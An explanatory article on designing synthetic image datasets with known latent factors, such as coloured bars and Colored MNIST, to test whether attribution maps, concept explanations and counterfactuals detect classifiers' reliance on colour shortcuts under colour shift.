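# Synthetic image datasets with controlled latent factors for testing explanation methods under colour shift

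## Why explanation research needs images with known causes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "horse", "wolf" or "fire engine". The label with the highest score is its prediction. Almost all image classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the pixel values through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts millions of numbers in this arithmetic, called weights, using labelled examples until most predictions are correct. Since nobody writes rules for what a horse looks like, and such rules can't simply be read off the weights, researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) build methods that try to identify what in a picture led a trained classifier to its prediction.

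Researchers can test explanation methods on artificial images. A program called the generator draws each image from a list of values for its latent factors, which are properties such as colour, rotation, thickness and length. Because researchers control these factors, they can change the colours in a second set of test images, see whether the classifier depended on colour, and then check whether the explanation revealed that dependence.

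### Three families of explanation

An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each pixel by its supposed importance to the classifier's output. The simplest kind, the gradient, measures how much the score for "horse" would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, another common method, works on a coarser grid deep inside the network and produces smooth blobs. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mention a well-known classifier that predicted "horse" because of a copyright tag in the corner of the photo. A good attribution map for that classifier would highlight the tag rather than the animal.

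A concept explanation gives a number for how much a named property, such as "red", matters to a classifier. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard method, TCAV. An analyst runs pictures of red things and random pictures through the network and records the intermediate values at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups, and the direction perpendicular to its dividing plane represents "red". The TCAV score is the fraction of fire-engine pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's "fire engine" score. Since any set of images yields some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and discard concepts whose score does not differ reliably from one half. They found that red mattered for fire engines,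 as expected. *FastCAV* (2025), which presents a faster way to compute the direction, reports the same for fire engines and ladybugs.

A counterfactual explanation is an altered image that shows what would have to change for the classifier to answer differently. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf", and the smallest edit that changes the label to "dog" replaces the snow with grass but leaves the animal unchanged. This edit suggests that the label depended on the snow. According to *FiRe* (2026), the other two families, attribution maps and concept explanations, identify regions or concepts associated with a prediction, while a counterfactual shows which visual evidence would need to be different.

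### The missing answer key

To judge whether an explanation is right, a researcher has to know what the classifier used, and nobody knows that for a photograph. A picture of a bird also contains branches, leaves and sky, and if a species appears only in front of trees, the trees predict the species about as well as the bird does. A person can outline the bird by hand, but the outline records what the person would look at. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) call the correct explanation of a real-world image ill-defined in general, because it depends on how the particular network works, which is what the explanation was supposed to uncover.

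Comparing several explanation methods is no substitute for knowing the causes, because the methods often disagree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explanation tools, and 21 of them had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The team also tested explanation methods on a standard photograph classifier. Two gradient-based methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, produced pixel rankings with almost no correlation (0.001). LIME and KernelSHAP, which score larger patches of the image, produced rankings that correlated at about 0.90. In 86% of responses about how they settle such conflicts, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they did not know.

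Some of this disagreement is expected, because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, many of the methods compute different quantities. On that view, a conflict between two maps is informative only if both explain the same output, at the same level of detail, against the same reference image. This seems right, but it doesn't help practitioners much, because two maps can both be calculated correctly and still leave open which one, if either, shows what the classifier relied on. Agreement between maps also proves little, since two methods can share a flaw.

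Judging explanation maps by eye is also unreliable, because an outline of a bird can look like a sensible reason for the answer "bird" even when the map barely depends on what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, which destroyed what the networks had learned. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed practically the same and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using a classifier. In Integrated Gradients maps, the signs of the scores were scrambled, but the shape of the bird in the test photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised.

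Researchers have also tried to score explanation maps automatically by masking parts of the photograph and measuring how the classifier's confidence changes. Domeniconi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 photographs with a deliberately useless map that gives the same middling value to every pixel except two. On two common masking-based scores, it did about as well as real explanation methods. Masking also produces unusual images, so confidence may drop because of the mask itself rather than the loss of what it covers.

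### Shortcuts, plausibility and faithfulness

The missing answer key does the most harm when a classifier has learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in training but is not part of the intended task, such as the copyright tag. Delzer and Bender also describe a pneumonia detector that relied on markers in the images instead of on the lungs. The markers differed between hospitals and correlated with how common pneumonia was at each one. Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same cue.

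Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions of a shortcut in use: a feature that works on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny malicious edits can overturn. In their view, under all three definitions the feature is easy to learn, and a network that learns only that feature has not solved the task.

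A model can even rely on a shortcut that isn't visible. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for AI-generated product photographs that scored 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The genuine photographs happened to be WebP files and the generated ones JPEG files, a difference that no heatmap over the photographs would have led anyone to consider. When the team converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254.

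People want an explanation to be plausible, meaning that it agrees with the reason they expect. A test has to establish faithfulness, or fidelity, which is agreement between the explanation and what the classifier uses. The distinction comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 work on language models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) follows them in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a test should return a grade rather than a pass or fail.

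A heatmap can be faithful to the classifier without looking plausible to a person, or the reverse. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every picture with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier will learn the cross, so a heatmap that highlights the cross is faithful, but a doctor who expected to see the tumour will probably call it a bad heatmap. A heatmap that highlights the tumour would match the doctor's expectation but misrepresent what the classifier uses. For this reason, DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, sorts tests by where their ground truth comes from. Tests based on hand-drawn annotations measure plausibility, while measuring faithfulness requires ground truth that follows from how the data were generated, which is feasible with synthetic images.

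### What a generator adds

A generator can be written as a function:

image = g(colour, rotation, thickness, length, noise)

Here "noise" means all the random detail that doesn't matter to the researcher, such as speckle in the background. The label is a second function that depends on only some of the factors. In a task of telling long bars from short ones, it depends on length alone. The Square dataset in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) has only four factors: the brightness of a square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) renders abstract block animals in three dimensions. The position of the arms determines the species, while colour, rotation and block shape are free to vary. *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau,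 Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews sixteen such datasets.

A researcher who controls the image generator can deliberately introduce a shortcut. Schuessler and colleagues do this by tying a factor to the label, for example by making one species blue more often than the other. Because their animals are invented, participants have no preconceptions about them. In an earlier study with photographs of horses, some participants had started to reason about riding equipment.

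The researcher can also carry out an intervention, which means redrawing an image with one factor changed and all the others fixed, the noise included. If *f* is the classifier's score for "long", then

*f*(g(red, rotation, thickness, length, noise)) − *f*(g(green, rotation, thickness, length, noise))

is the effect of colour on that score for that one bar. Nothing comparable is easy with a photograph. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, note that taking a feature out of a natural image means filling the space with a guess, and the guess may introduce artefacts of its own.

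Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also warn against confusing the factors that determine an image's label with the factors that a trained classifier uses. The generator's author knows the first set before training, but the second has to be measured. Many synthetic tests assume that an accurate classifier uses the factors that determine the label. This can be reasonable. Domeniconi and colleagues drew circles, squares and triangles in random colours, with the same pool of backgrounds for every class, so that neither colour nor background could help identify the class. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy, presumably by using the shapes. But if nearly all the long bars in the training images are red, a network that uses colour and a network that uses length will both score highly on similar test images. An explanation that names colour is faithful for the first network but false for the second.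 Testing explanations with a planted shortcut therefore requires measuring which factors the classifier uses.

### Why colour is the usual test cue

A colour shift is any difference in colour statistics between training and test images, whether the colours themselves are new or only their link to the label has changed. Rotation or thickness could serve for the same kind of experiment, and sometimes do. Colour has practical advantages, starting with the fact that it is one argument of the generator and that changing it leaves every outline where it was. (The contrast with the background can still change. A yellow bar on white has fainter edges than a blue one.)

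Networks also learn to rely on colour very readily. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on simple shapes whose colour, scale, shape and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, so a network could have used any of them. They then tested the networks on combinations absent from training, such as the colour of one class with the shape of another, and counted how often the prediction followed each cue. All three types of network followed colour almost 100% of the time. For two of the types, every other cue scored 33.3%, the chance level for three classes. The order of preference held over ten training runs, and when the team left colour out, scale took its place. Their explanation is that networks tend to favour cues with a short description, and colour has a very short one.

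Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The network learned the colour almost at once and the digit only later.

None of this shows that classifiers of photographs rely on colour to the same extent. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that one common type of network relied mainly on local shape. Synthetic images that lead classifiers to rely heavily on colour are still useful for testing explanations, because the resulting classifiers have a known fault.

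The last reason is that colour occupies the same pixels as the object. A heatmap can highlight a copyright tag because the tag has its own location in the image. But a heatmap that covers a red bar is equally consistent with a classifier that uses the bar's colour and one that uses its length. Colour is therefore especially hard for attribution maps, whereas a concept explanation can at least name "red", and a counterfactual can change the bar's colour.

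### Three questions about a colour shift

Users would like to know whether an explanation made on the old colours predicts failure on the new ones before that failure happens. It can when the shortcut has its own location. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a classifier trained with a small marker in one corner as a shortcut. On marked images, the Grad-CAM map peaked inside that corner every time, and the gradient map did so 96% of the time. Accuracy was 98.0% with the marker and 63.0% without it, so the maps were a valid warning of the drop. It is much less clear whether a warning is possible when the shortcut is spread over the object itself.

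It is hard to judge whether an explanation of an image in a new colour matches what the classifier does with that image. Given a purple bar, a network that relied on red may fall back on length or treat purple as the nearest familiar colour. The same difficulty arises with the textbook's clean images, which have no marker. Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner in 92% of them and the gradient map in 56%, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* takes this to mean that the classifier still relied on the corner. That may well be true, since a missing marker can count as evidence for another class, but the position of a peak can't establish it. Testing it would require changing the corner and checking how the output responds.

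Many explanation tools have parts of their own that can fail on new colours, separately from the classifier. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) notes that counterfactual methods often depend on an additional image-generating model. If that model was trained only on red and green bars, it may be unable to draw a purple one, and the "smallest change" it produces will then include a repainting unrelated to the classifier. Attribution maps can fail in a simpler way. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between that pixel and a reference image, which is commonly plain black. With a black reference, a black bar in the new palette gets a score of zero at every pixel, however much the classifier depends on it.

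## Choosing the factors and drawing the images

A generator for this kind of test can be very simple. Take an invented example, the coloured bar. The program draws one bar in the middle of a black image of 64 by 64 pixels. It picks the values of four factors independently, and every value in a range is equally likely:

- hue: anywhere on the colour circle, at full saturation and brightness
- rotation: 0 to 180 degrees
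- thickness: 2 to 6 pixels
- length: 10 to 40 pixels

A bar longer than 25 pixels gets the label "long" and any other bar gets "short", so each class has about half of the images. Hue, rotation and thickness do not affect the label.

### Factors and ranges

A test needs a factor that sets the label, a factor that can serve as the shortcut, and at least one factor that does neither. The irrelevant factor is easy to leave out, but without it the test could not detect an explanation method that rates every factor as important.

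The standard collections of images with known factors come from research on disentanglement, which trains networks to represent each factor by a separate number. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains squares, ellipses and hearts at 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 by 32 positions. Each combination appears once, giving 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Colour is listed as a factor, but its only value is white, so Scimeca and colleagues had to add red, green and blue copies to study it, which brought the total to 2,949,120. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) has ten hues each for the floor, the wall and the object, along with 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 viewing angles, for a total of 480,000 images. Because the three colours vary independently, a researcher can plant the shortcut either in the wall's colour, which is separate from the object in the picture, or in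 the object's colour, which covers the same pixels as its shape.

A complete grid can leave few images when only two factors vary. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, wanted to vary two factors and hold the rest fixed. In 3D Shapes, that leaves 80 images for object hue and size. In dSprites, which has no usable colour, it leaves 240 for size and rotation. They therefore wrote their own generator, FactoShapes, which samples an object's hue, size and position from continuous ranges. It can produce any number of images, and they used 100,000.

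The image frame limits the ranges of the factors. Gupta and colleagues calculate how far the largest object can move from the centre without being cut off, and apply that limit to objects of every size. In the coloured-bar dataset, the corners of the longest and thickest bar lie √(20² + 3²) ≈ 20.2 pixels from its centre. A builder can therefore shift any bar by up to 11 pixels in each direction, at any rotation, without cutting it off.

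The images can be small, which lets a researcher train many classifiers, some with a shortcut and some without. *Synbols* (Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) describes a generator that draws letters and other characters in more than 1,000 fonts. The characters are still readable at 8 by 8 pixels, and 16 by 16 is enough for most of the generator's features if sizes don't vary too much. Most of the paper's experiments used 32 by 32 images, and training on 100,000 of them took about three minutes for most networks.

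### Independent and linked factors

A classifier gains nothing by using colour if the generator draws every factor independently, so planting a shortcut means breaking that independence.

Researchers who start from an existing dataset do this by sampling images unevenly. *dSprites* contains every combination of factor values equally often, but *A Generative Model of Symmetry Transformations* (2024) resamples it so that squares appear at any rotation but only in one quarter of the frame, while ellipses cluster around the middle and rotate by at most 90 degrees. A classifier could then tell many squares from ellipses by position. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) keeps only the red and yellow cubes and cylinders of 3D Shapes and changes the proportions of the factor values to produce four types of shift.

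A generator lets the researcher specify the distribution directly. In Synbols, one line of code can fix a character's size or widen the range of its positions, and a second, more flexible interface lets two factors depend on each other. *ProDAS* (Müller, Ardizzone and Köthe, 2023) goes further by separating the distribution of the factors from the program that draws them. Its default program draws circles, squares and triangles of any size, position, rotation and colour, with nine textures for objects and backgrounds. The same program can draw images from several distributions at once, and one of the paper's examples is a test set that differs from the training set only in colour. This separation is worth copying in any test of colour shift, because if the training and test images come from two different scripts, a small difference in how the scripts draw edges could be mistaken for an effect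 of colour.

Researchers can also choose the label first. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) starts with a random binary label called "type". The type has no direct effect on the image but changes the probabilities of other factors in an extended version of 3D Shapes. A classifier can infer the type only from those factors, so the researcher knows that every cue it uses is indirect.

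The same generator rejects any combination of factors that fails a condition on brightness. Rejection can link factors that the program drew independently. Suppose a researcher scatters bars over the whole frame and discards every image in which a bar crosses the border. Long bars cross it more often, so fewer of them survive, and those that do tend to be closer to the middle. Position then predicts length, which is the label. An easy check is to train a simple classifier, after all rejections, to predict the label from every factor except the task factor. If it beats chance, the other factors carry information about the label.

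### What sets the label

The coloured bar has the simplest possible rule, a threshold on one factor. Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, used a richer one for Artificial Iris, which they made specifically to test explanations. Their program draws flowers of 128 by 128 pixels with five independent factors: petal length, petal width, sepal length, sepal width, and a colour between red and magenta. All the factor values lie between 0 and 1. A flower belongs to class A if it meets both of these conditions, and to class B otherwise:

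0.33 × petal length + 0.33 × petal width + 0.33 × colour < 0.5

0.33 × petal length + 0.33 × petal width + 0.33 × sepal length > 0.4

Each condition corresponds to a plane in the space of factor values, so the right explanation for a flower depends on which plane it is close to. Close to the first plane, a small change in colour can change the class. Close to the second, a small change in sepal length can change the class, but a small change in colour can't. Sepal width never affects the class, so it serves as the irrelevant factor that every such test should include. Colour helps determine the class, so a classifier that uses it has not taken a shortcut.

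Vlassopoulos and colleagues trained a network on 4,000 flowers, and it classified 98.75% of 2,000 new ones correctly. They conclude that the network's dividing line must be very close to the two planes, at least for flowers from the same source. The inference seems fair, because the factors are independent and none can stand in for another.

A label can also depend on a missing object. In *Discriminative Attribution Dataset B*, Adjavon, Eckstein and Funke (2025) define three classes by whether the circle, square or triangle is missing from the image, and supply a trained classifier with the images. This case is deliberately hard for heatmaps because a missing shape leaves no obvious pixels to highlight.

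Some label noise arises by itself when the generator picks the label before the other factors. A particle-physics paper, *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026), includes a toy dataset of drawn 1s and 7s. The program picks the digit, then samples the tilt of the stem and the length of the top bar from distributions that depend on that digit. For a 1, the bar length is centred on 5 pixels with a standard deviation of 2. Where the distributions for the two digits overlap, no classifier can be certain which digit was picked.

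A researcher can also add noise by flipping some labels at random, which weakens the intended cue. The order of the steps then affects which cue is better. Suppose the program flips 10% of the bar labels, so that length predicts the label at most 90% of the time. If it then chooses colours that match the flipped labels in 95% of images, colour is the better cue, and training rewards a classifier for preferring it. If the colours match the original labels in 95% of images instead, they agree with the flipped labels in 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%, and length is the better cue. The description "10% label noise and a 95% colour link" fits both datasets, even though they test opposite situations.

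It is sensible to start without flipping any labels. The data already contain a little noise, because one bar in fifteen has a length within a pixel of the cut-off and is nearly impossible for a person or a network to classify. Leaving out lengths between 23 and 27 pixels would remove most of this noise.

### Published generators compared

One published dataset has the same four factors as the coloured bar, plus position and background noise. In *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, Bahador (2025) drew 50,000 images, each 224 by 224 pixels, of single straight lines on black to study how vision transformers, a common type of network, perceive them. Length ranges from 20 to 100 pixels, thickness from 1 to 5 in whole pixels, and rotation over the full circle. The colours come from a fixed list that includes red, green, blue and teal. The dataset has no classes because the network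 had to estimate all of these values, but a threshold on length would create them.

Anyone who does that should first remove the link between line length and position. To keep each line inside the frame, the program starts it at least its length plus its thickness away from every edge. A line of length 100 and thickness 5 has to start between pixels 105 and 118 in each direction, almost in the centre, while a line of length 20 and thickness 1 can start anywhere from 21 to 202. So a line that lies wholly near an edge must be short. This did no obvious harm to Bahador's study, but a classifier of long and short lines could use position as a cue. To prevent this, the program should give every line the margin that the longest one needs and place lines by their midpoints, which roughly halves that margin.

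Two other datasets are nearly suitable but lack colour. One contains drawn digits 1 and 7 that vary in bar length, tilt, stroke thickness and overall rotation. *VAE-CE* (2021) uses the other, which has ten classes of small line drawings with 10,000 training images per class. Each class is a particular combination of lines, each with a given orientation, length and position.

In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2019) measure factors in existing images instead of setting them in advance. They start with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They enlarge each digit fourfold, turn it into pure black and white, and reduce it to a skeleton, a thin line down the middle of the stroke. The length of the skeleton gives the stroke length, and twice the average distance from the skeleton to the edge gives the thickness. They compute slant from how the ink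 is distributed, and measure width with a slanted frame because an upright box would make every leaning digit seem wide. They can also thin or thicken the strokes, but they can't redraw the same digit with a longer stroke and everything else unchanged. Morpho-MNIST therefore offers realistic variation but only a few true interventions.

| Dataset | Source | Factors | Images | Made for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
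| dSprites | Matthey and colleagues | shape, size, rotation, position (all white) | 737,280 | disentanglement |
| 3D Shapes | Burgess and Kim | floor, wall and object hue, size, shape, viewing angle | 480,000 | disentanglement |
| Morpho-MNIST | Castro and colleagues | stroke thickness and length, slant, width, height (measured) | 70,000, as in MNIST | judging learned representations |
| Artificial Iris | Vlassopoulos and colleagues | petal and sepal length and width, colour | 6,000 | testing explanations |
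| Synbols | Lacoste and colleagues | character, font, language, position, size, rotation, bold, italic, plus colours and textures | any number | probing learning algorithms |
| ProDAS | Müller and colleagues | shape, size, position, rotation, colours, textures | any number | disentanglement, causal discovery, unfamiliar inputs |
| FactoShapes | Gupta and colleagues | hue, size, position | any number | disentanglement |
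| Coloured lines | Bahador | colour, rotation, thickness, length, position, noise | 50,000 | studying vision transformers |

ProDAS is probably the best starting point for a colour-shift test, since it already has free colours and separate distributions. 3D Shapes is the easiest choice for someone who doesn't want to draw any images, if ten hues are enough. Artificial Iris has the clearest ground truth, but its colours cover only the short stretch from red to magenta.

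### Counting pixels instead of measuring length

The coloured bar has a flaw that independent sampling doesn't prevent. Leaving aside effects at the edges, the number of coloured pixels is thickness times length, so longer bars tend to have more of them. How strong is the link? A factor that varies uniformly over a range of width *w* has variance *w*²/12. Thickness therefore has mean 4 and variance 16/12 = 4/3, and length has mean 25 and variance 900/12 = 75. Because the two are independent:

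covariance of pixel count and length = 4 × 75 = 300

variance of pixel count = (4² + 4/3) × (25² + 75) − (4 × 25)² ≈ 2,133

correlation = 300 / √(2,133 × 75) = 0.75

A classifier can get 78% of the images right without measuring length, by labelling an image "long" whenever it has more than about 94 coloured pixels. A network that stalls around 80% accuracy may therefore only be counting coloured pixels, though one that reaches 99% must be using a better cue.

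A bar's pixel count is its length times its thickness, so better sampling can't remove the correlation between length and pixel count. Giving all bars the same thickness raises the correlation to 1, and widening the thickness range to between 2 and 10 pixels lowers it only to 0.65. The researcher could instead choose the pixel count independently of length and calculate the thickness from the two, but then long bars would be thin and thickness would become the unintended cue.

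The link is easy to test for, though. Draw a set of bars that all have 100 coloured pixels, with lengths from 17 to 40 and thickness set to 100 divided by length. A classifier that counts pixels will give nearly all of them the same answer, while one that measures length will still sort them correctly. (In this set thickness gives the length away, but a network trained on the original images had no reason to learn that.)

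Gupta and colleagues describe a related problem with colour. They draw hue and size independently, but changing the hue affects every pixel of the object, whereas changing the size affects only a band along its edge. Hue therefore has a larger effect on the image when the object is larger. The largest coloured bar covers 240 pixels and the smallest covers 20, so recolouring the largest changes twelve times as many pixels. A classifier may then appear more sensitive to colour when the bar is long. Researchers should compare bars with similar pixel counts before concluding that it is.

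Changing the hue can also change the brightness. At full saturation, red lights up one of a screen's three colour channels and yellow lights up two, so changing the bar from red to yellow makes it brighter. A researcher can check for this by converting the images to grey and training a classifier to recover the hue. If the classifier succeeds, some of what looks like reliance on colour could be reliance on brightness, and the researcher should choose equally bright colours.

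### Rotation and blended edges

A bar looks the same after half a turn, so the example stops at 180 degrees. If rotation covered the full circle, every image would have two correct rotation values, and a network that couldn't tell 10 degrees from 190 would appear insensitive to rotation even though it detects the bar's orientation. An ellipse has the same symmetry, a square repeats every 90 degrees, and a plain circle, one of the default shapes in ProDAS, has no visible rotation.

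Researchers have dealt with rotational symmetry in several ways. *DSReg* (2026) restricts dSprites to a quarter turn, on the grounds that an image does not uniquely determine rotation over a full turn. Scimeca and colleagues keep all the images but give identical-looking squares the same rotation label. Tonnaer uses a coloured arrow, which looks different at every angle. To check a new generator, one can draw pairs of images whose factor lists differ only in rotation and compare them pixel by pixel. Any identical or nearly identical pair points to a symmetry.

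Even with the right range, bars at 1 degree and 179 degrees look almost the same. Hue is also circular, with red at both ends of the scale. Size is not, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift*, because enlarging the biggest object never produces the smallest. This difference matters when testing whether a network encodes a factor. Gupta and colleagues used a simple linear model to read hue and size from a network's internal values. The model scored 0.95 when picking the right interval, which shows that the information was present, but only 0.79 when predicting plain numbers. They attribute the gap to the circular scale.

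Most drawing programs smooth edges by giving a partly covered pixel a mixture of the bar's colour and the background's. A horizontal bar 2 pixels thick that doesn't line up with the pixel grid touches three rows, and only one of them has the pure colour. A bar 6 pixels thick touches seven rows, and five are pure. Thin bars therefore have weaker colour, which links thickness to colour even though the program chose them independently.

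On a black background, the blended pixels at a bar's edges are a darker shade of the bar's hue. Other backgrounds are riskier because blending can create new hues. Red bars on green have dark yellow edges, so a later test with yellow bars would not show the network an entirely new colour. Comparing all the pixel colours in the training images with the test palette will identify this overlap. Plotting each bar's average colour against its thickness will show the weaker colour of thin bars.

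Turning off the smoothing keeps the colours pure but rounds the thickness to whole pixels and makes slanted bars jagged. Stroke measurements would also jump in coarse steps at the digits' original size, so Castro and colleagues enlarge the digits before measuring them. Their measuring procedure is also a good check on any generator, because the measured thickness and length of the finished bars can be compared with the values the program was supposed to draw.

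### Factors that are too easy or too hard to see

If a network can barely detect length, it will rely on colour because it has no alternative, and the experiment will reveal little about shortcuts. Bahador's line images show how quickly visibility can decline. In the coloured version, the median error in estimating a line's angle was 33.5 degrees for the shortest lines and 2.4 for the longest. For lines one pixel thick, the average error was 39.5 degrees in colour and 32.3 in white.

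Errors also varied with colour, and were largest for blue and purple lines and smallest for orange and pink ones. Bahador compares this to human colour perception, but contrast may be a simpler explanation, because the easiest colours (cyan, yellow, white, pink and orange) are all bright and stand out against black. Training on orange lines and testing on blue ones could therefore make the task harder just by lowering the contrast.

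How visible a factor is also depends on the network. On the default Synbols task of recognising 48 characters, Lacoste and colleagues got 95% accuracy from a 12-layer network and 15% from a much simpler one, both trained on 100,000 images. With a million images, the simpler network reached 63%, so a factor that seems invisible may only need more training data.

A factor can also be too easy, as colour was for the networks of Scimeca and colleagues. If a network always relies entirely on colour, the test can't show whether an explanation method detects partial reliance. Moving the two colours closer together or weakening their link to the label gives intermediate cases. Synbols includes an extreme case in the other direction, a setting called Camouflage, where character and background have the same mix of pixel colours and only the texture reveals the character. The 12-layer network still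 reached 90% there, while a four-layer one fell from 70% to 30%.

One way to check for both problems is to train the intended type of network to recognise each factor separately, on images with independent factors, before planting any shortcut, and to note the accuracy and training time. *Failing Conceptually* (2021) reports accuracies of this kind for dSprites, including 52% for rotation. Symmetry, rather than rotation being hard to see, could account for most of that low score. Because a square looks the same at four rotations and an ellipse at two, a network that made no other errors would be right a quarter of the time for squares, half the time for ellipses and every time for hearts, or about 58% on average.

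## Building a colour-shifted test set and reading the accuracy on it

A colour shift changes only the distribution from which the drawing program takes its colours. Suppose the training bars are red or green and most of the long ones are red. Two quantities describe this arrangement: p(colour), the share of bars of a given colour, and p(long | colour), the share of those bars that are long. A researcher can change either quantity or remove particular pairings of colour and length, and the classifier's accuracy means something different in each case.

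### Three ways to shift the colours

In a new-palette shift, the test set contains colours for which p(colour) was zero in training, such as blue and purple. The program picks rotation, thickness and length as before, then chooses blue or purple with equal probability. This random choice is important because, if the long test bars were purple and the short ones blue, a classifier that uses only colour might treat purple like red and score nearly 100%, which would hide the fact that it ignores length.

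A correlation shift keeps p(colour) fixed and changes p(long | colour). The program gives each bar the colour that matches its label (red for long, green for short) with probability *a*, and the other colour otherwise. Training might use *a* = 0.9 and the test *a* = 0.1. Half the bars are red in both sets because the two classes are equally large. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes another procedure, which picks the colour by coin toss and then keeps the image with probability 1 − ψ if colour and label match and ψ if they don't. This discards half of the images on average, but it would also work with a finished dataset such as 3D Shapes, where a researcher can select images but not draw new ones.

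A held-out combination pairs a colour and a length that both occur in training, but never together. For example, the program might reject every green bar longer than 35 pixels during training and use only such bars in the test. Rejecting only those bars would make green a sign of a short bar. Also rejecting green bars under 15 pixels removes equal numbers from both classes and keeps p(long | green) at one half.

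A correlation shift becomes a test of held-out combinations when colour is perfectly correlated with another factor in the training set. If every long training bar is red and every short one is green, every bar in the reversed test set combines length and colour in a way that never appeared in training. Many published experiments are of this kind, so it is worth checking whether the training set contained any exceptions.

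These shifts have no common scale. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) define the intensity of a shift as the fraction of the test distribution's range that lies outside the training range. A palette that is half new has an intensity of 0.5. Reversing the colour link from 90% to 10% has an intensity of zero, because every pairing occurs in both sets, yet it can drastically reduce a classifier's accuracy. Friedman and Chowers intend the measure only for shifts in which the rule connecting images to labels stays fixed and the images are spread fairly evenly over their range. They also measured the average distance from each test image to the nearest training image, and found that the accuracy of many networks fell roughly linearly as the test images moved further from the training range. An equivalent for palettes is the angle between hues. If the training colours are red and green,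 yellow is 60 degrees from the nearest training hue and blue is 120.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known correlation shift is Colored MNIST, the set of red and green handwritten digits. It comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), in which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built it in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 0.25.
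3. Colour the digit red if the flipped label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with probability 0.2 in one training set, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test set.

A classifier that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in all three sets. One that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training sets, but 10% of the time in the test set. Ordinary training favours colour because it is the more accurate cue in the training sets. As expected, the network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set. A network trained on grey copies of the images scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test set.

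No rule based only on digit class and colour can exceed 85% accuracy over the two training sets together. The ordinary network did exceed it, so it had presumably memorised some individual images as well. On the test set, always following colour would give 10% and always following shape would give 75%. The network scored 17.1%, about a ninth of the way from 10% to 75%, so it seems to have followed shape in about one in nine of the images where shape and colour pointed to different answers.

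The label flips make colour the better cue, but colour then also carries information about which labels the program flipped. In the training set with 90% agreement, a red 3 has the label 1 in 75% of cases, so 1 is the better prediction. In the test set, a red 3 has that label in under 4% of cases. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, point out that Colored MNIST differs in this way from the six other datasets they compare, where the correct label for a given image probably stays the same. Coloured bars with no flipped labels are easier to interpret, since length gives the right answer in every test set.

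Arjovsky and colleagues created the dataset to test invariant risk minimization, a training method that penalises a network for using cues whose link to the label differs between training sets. The method reached 66.9% accuracy on the test set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later used each of the three sets in turn as the test set. When they chose the training settings using images like the training images, invariant risk minimization averaged 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used images like the test images instead, invariant risk minimization averaged 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. A researcher who tunes a classifier on colour-shifted images may therefore get one that relies less on colour than an ordinary classifier would, which leaves less for an explanation to reveal.

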